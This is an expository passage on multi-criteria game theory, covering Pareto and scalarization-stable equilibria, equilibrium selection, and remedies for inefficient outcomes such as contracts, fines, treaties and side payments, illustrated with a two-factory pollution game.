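A player whose utility applies to averages and rises with every criterion never prefers a dominated list, so an equilibrium among such players is a Pareto equilibrium. By the weighting theorem, it is also an equilibrium for some positive weights, although those weights may not single it out. For example, the athlete is indifferent between running and lifting under equal weights, but alternating maximizes his product utility.

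A player who applies his utility function to each outcome and then averages the results may choose a strategy whose average payoffs are not Pareto optimal. Lin and colleagues give an example with one player, whose utility is the sum of the square roots of his payoffs in two criteria. His three actions give payoffs of (0.4, 0.4), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The first has a utility of about 1.26 and the others have a utility of 1, so he chooses the first. But an even mixture of the other two gives average payoffs of (0.5, 0.5), which are better in both criteria.

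In games with several steps, the analyst also has to choose whether to apply the outcomes reading to the reward at each step, as Lin and colleagues do, or to the total reward of the whole play, as Felten and colleagues do. The two can give different answers when the utility is not a weighted sum.

#### Equilibria that miss the joint optima

Mannion and Rădulescu (2023), in *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*, asked whether players with different utilities would settle on a joint optimum. In their game, both players always receive the same list:

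| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| **R** | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

One study compared two kinds of utility, both applied to average payoffs: weighted sums and Cobb-Douglas utilities, which have the form p₁^w p₂^(1−w) and favour payoffs that are balanced across the two criteria. It searched 10,201 mixed profiles and the same number of weight pairs, and recorded the equilibria and joint optima.

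With weighted sums, every pair of weights left at least one equilibrium that was a joint optimum. We can confirm this by hand. Whatever the row player's weight, "both R" is an equilibrium if the column player's weight on the first criterion is at most 2/3, and "both L" is one if that weight is at least 1/3. At least one of these conditions always holds, and both profiles are joint optima.

With Cobb-Douglas utilities, no equilibrium was a joint optimum for some pairs of weights. Mannion and Rădulescu found these cases on a grid and left a proof for later, but an exact example is easy to construct. If the row player's weight w is 0.05 and the column player's is 0.58, the only equilibrium is for the row player to always choose R and the column player to choose L with probability 0.45, which gives the list (1.45, 2.1). If the row player instead chose L with probability 0.2 and the column player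 with probability 0.38, the list would be (1.456, 2.116), which is better in both criteria and therefore for both players.

Mannion and Rădulescu conclude that analysts should work from the players' utilities, because the joint optima may include no stable profile. This is sound advice for predicting or advising independent players, though a planner could still impose the better profile. In this example, the equilibrium is a Pareto equilibrium but not a joint optimum.

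Mannion and Rădulescu also let pairs of simple learning programs play the game 20,000 times, in 100 separate runs for each choice of utilities. When the row player cared only about the first criterion and the column player only about the second, no run ended at the one equilibrium that is a joint optimum. They attribute this to the strong disagreement between the players. A tie also contributes, because once the column player chooses R, the row player gets 1 whatever he does. He therefore has no reason to choose R, which would raise the column player's payoff from 2 to 3. Any positive weight on the second criterion would give him one.

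### Choosing among several equilibria

When a game has several equilibria, players who each aim for their favourite may not reach any of them. If each of the two friends goes to the meeting place he prefers, they miss each other. Players need a common rule for selecting an equilibrium, even if they can't make binding agreements.

One rule is to discard every equilibrium that another equilibrium dominates. For fixed weights, at least one equilibrium always remains if the strategy sets are closed and bounded and the payoffs are continuous. The mixed equilibria then form a nonempty, closed and bounded set, so one of them has the highest total payoff, and no other equilibrium can dominate it. A profile that is not an equilibrium can still dominate it, however. In the factory game with weights of 0.7, "both dirty" survives the rule because it is the only equilibrium. The rule can also leave a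 tie, as it does for the friends, who could settle it by flipping a shared coin.

The rule can mislead if we apply it before we know the weights. At s = 2, every profile of the factory game is a Pareto equilibrium, so the equilibria that no other equilibrium dominates are the joint optima, including "both clean". But "both clean" is stable only if neither factory puts more than half the weight on profit, so recommending it as an equilibrium assumes that the factories have such preferences.

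De Marco and Morgan (2007), in *A refinement concept for equilibria in multicriteria games via stable scalarizations*, look for equilibria that don't depend on exact weights. An equilibrium x is scalarization-stable if there are weights under which x is an equilibrium and, for all weights close enough to these, some equilibrium lies close to x. So a small mistake in estimating the weights moves the prediction only slightly. This condition is much weaker than that of an ideal equilibrium, which remains an equilibrium under any weights.

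In the factory game at s = 2, a factory mixes only if its weight on profit is exactly 1/2, so only the four pure profiles are scalarization-stable. The earlier search over a grid of weights found the same four profiles, so in this game it missed only equilibria that are not scalarization-stable.

De Marco and Morgan (2009), in *On Multicriteria Games with Uncountable Sets of Equilibria*, compare this test with a more familiar one, which asks whether an equilibrium survives every small change in the payoffs. In one of their games, player 1 gets (1, 0) from T and (0, 1) from B whatever player 2 does. Player 2 has one criterion and gets 1 for answering T with L or B with R, and 0 otherwise. The equilibria form a continuous path from (B, R) to (T, L), with three straight pieces:

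- Player 1 chooses T with a probability below 1/2, and player 2 chooses R.
- Player 1 mixes equally, and player 2 does anything.
- Player 1 chooses T with a probability above 1/2, and player 2 chooses L.

Every equilibrium on the path survives small changes in the payoffs, because the perturbed game has a similar path nearby. Ordinary games, by contrast, typically have a finite, odd number of equilibria. Only the two ends of the path are scalarization-stable. In another game, an entire segment of equilibria is scalarization-stable because player 2 is indifferent between his actions along it, so this test does not always narrow the choice to a few equilibria.

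Neither test considers whether the players are well off. "Both dirty" is scalarization-stable at s = 2 and gives each factory (2, 1).

Bargaining between factions is another way to narrow the choice. De Marco and Morgan apply the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to a game in which player 1 has three actions and two criteria, and the weak Pareto equilibria form four connected families. The solution leaves two separate profiles and one curve. Only one profile remains if the equilibrium must also survive small mistakes by the players, and it gives each of player 1's two factions half of what it could have hoped for. For games with a potential for each criterion, Lampariello and colleagues select an equilibrium using a similar product of gains.

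Players who learn by trial and error may not follow any of these rules. In Mannion and Rădulescu's weighted-sum game, when the weights were both 1/2, the learning programs reached "both L" in 45 runs and "both R" in 55, and never reached the mixed equilibrium. When the weights were 0.62 and 0.38, they reached "both R" in 86 runs and "both L" in 13.

### When every equilibrium is inefficient

If all the equilibria are worse for everyone than some other profile, a better rule for choosing among them cannot help. The players, or somebody with authority over them, have to change the game.

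The most direct change is a binding agreement. With weights of 0.7 at s = 2, both factories gain 1.6 by signing a contract to run clean. They need a court or other means of enforcing it, because each would gain 0.4 by breaking it.

A fine can replace a contract. Suppose a factory that runs dirty pays f units of profit. Running dirty then changes its own profit by 1 − f and its air by −1. A factory with weight 0.7 on profit runs clean if f is above 4/7. If we don't know the weights, a fine of 1 is enough, since running dirty leaves profit unchanged and worsens the factory's own air. "Both clean" becomes the only Pareto equilibrium, so neither factory pays the fine.

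A fine that works for all weights can still be a mistake. At s = 1/2, two factories with weight 0.9 on profit get 3.4 each if both run dirty and 3.1 if both run clean. The fine of 1 would make them run clean and leave both worse off. We therefore need more information to decide whether to impose a fine than to design one that works.

A shared limit can also help, but it can leave one factory worse off than having no treaty. Suppose a treaty requires p + q ≤ 1, again at s = 2 with weights of 0.7. Each factory wants to run dirty as often as the treaty allows, so every profile with p + q = 1 is an equilibrium. At p = q = 1/2, each factory gets 2.5, which is more than the 1.7 it gets without the treaty but less than the 3.3 it gets when both run clean. At p = 0 and q = 1, A gets only 1.3. Separate limits of 1/2 for each factory would leave p = q = 1/2 as the only equilibrium.

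Finally, the players can pay one another. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) argue that players who can transfer payoffs should be expected to choose the strategies with the largest total payoff, and to divide it according to how much each can threaten the others. In a multi-criteria game, usually only some criteria can be transferred. The factories can transfer profit but not clean air, so we measure both payoffs in units of profit.

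Suppose s = 1/2, A puts weight 0.9 on profit and B puts weight 0.6 on it. A unit of air is then worth 1/9 of a unit of profit to A and 2/3 to B. Without an agreement both run dirty, and their payoffs in units of profit are about 3.78 and 5.17. The total is largest when A runs dirty and B runs clean, which gives 4.33 and 4.83. B loses 0.33 and A gains 0.56, so any payment from A to B between these two amounts leaves both better off. Each factory's strongest threat is to run dirty, as it would without an agreement, so they split the net gain equally and A pays B about 0.44.
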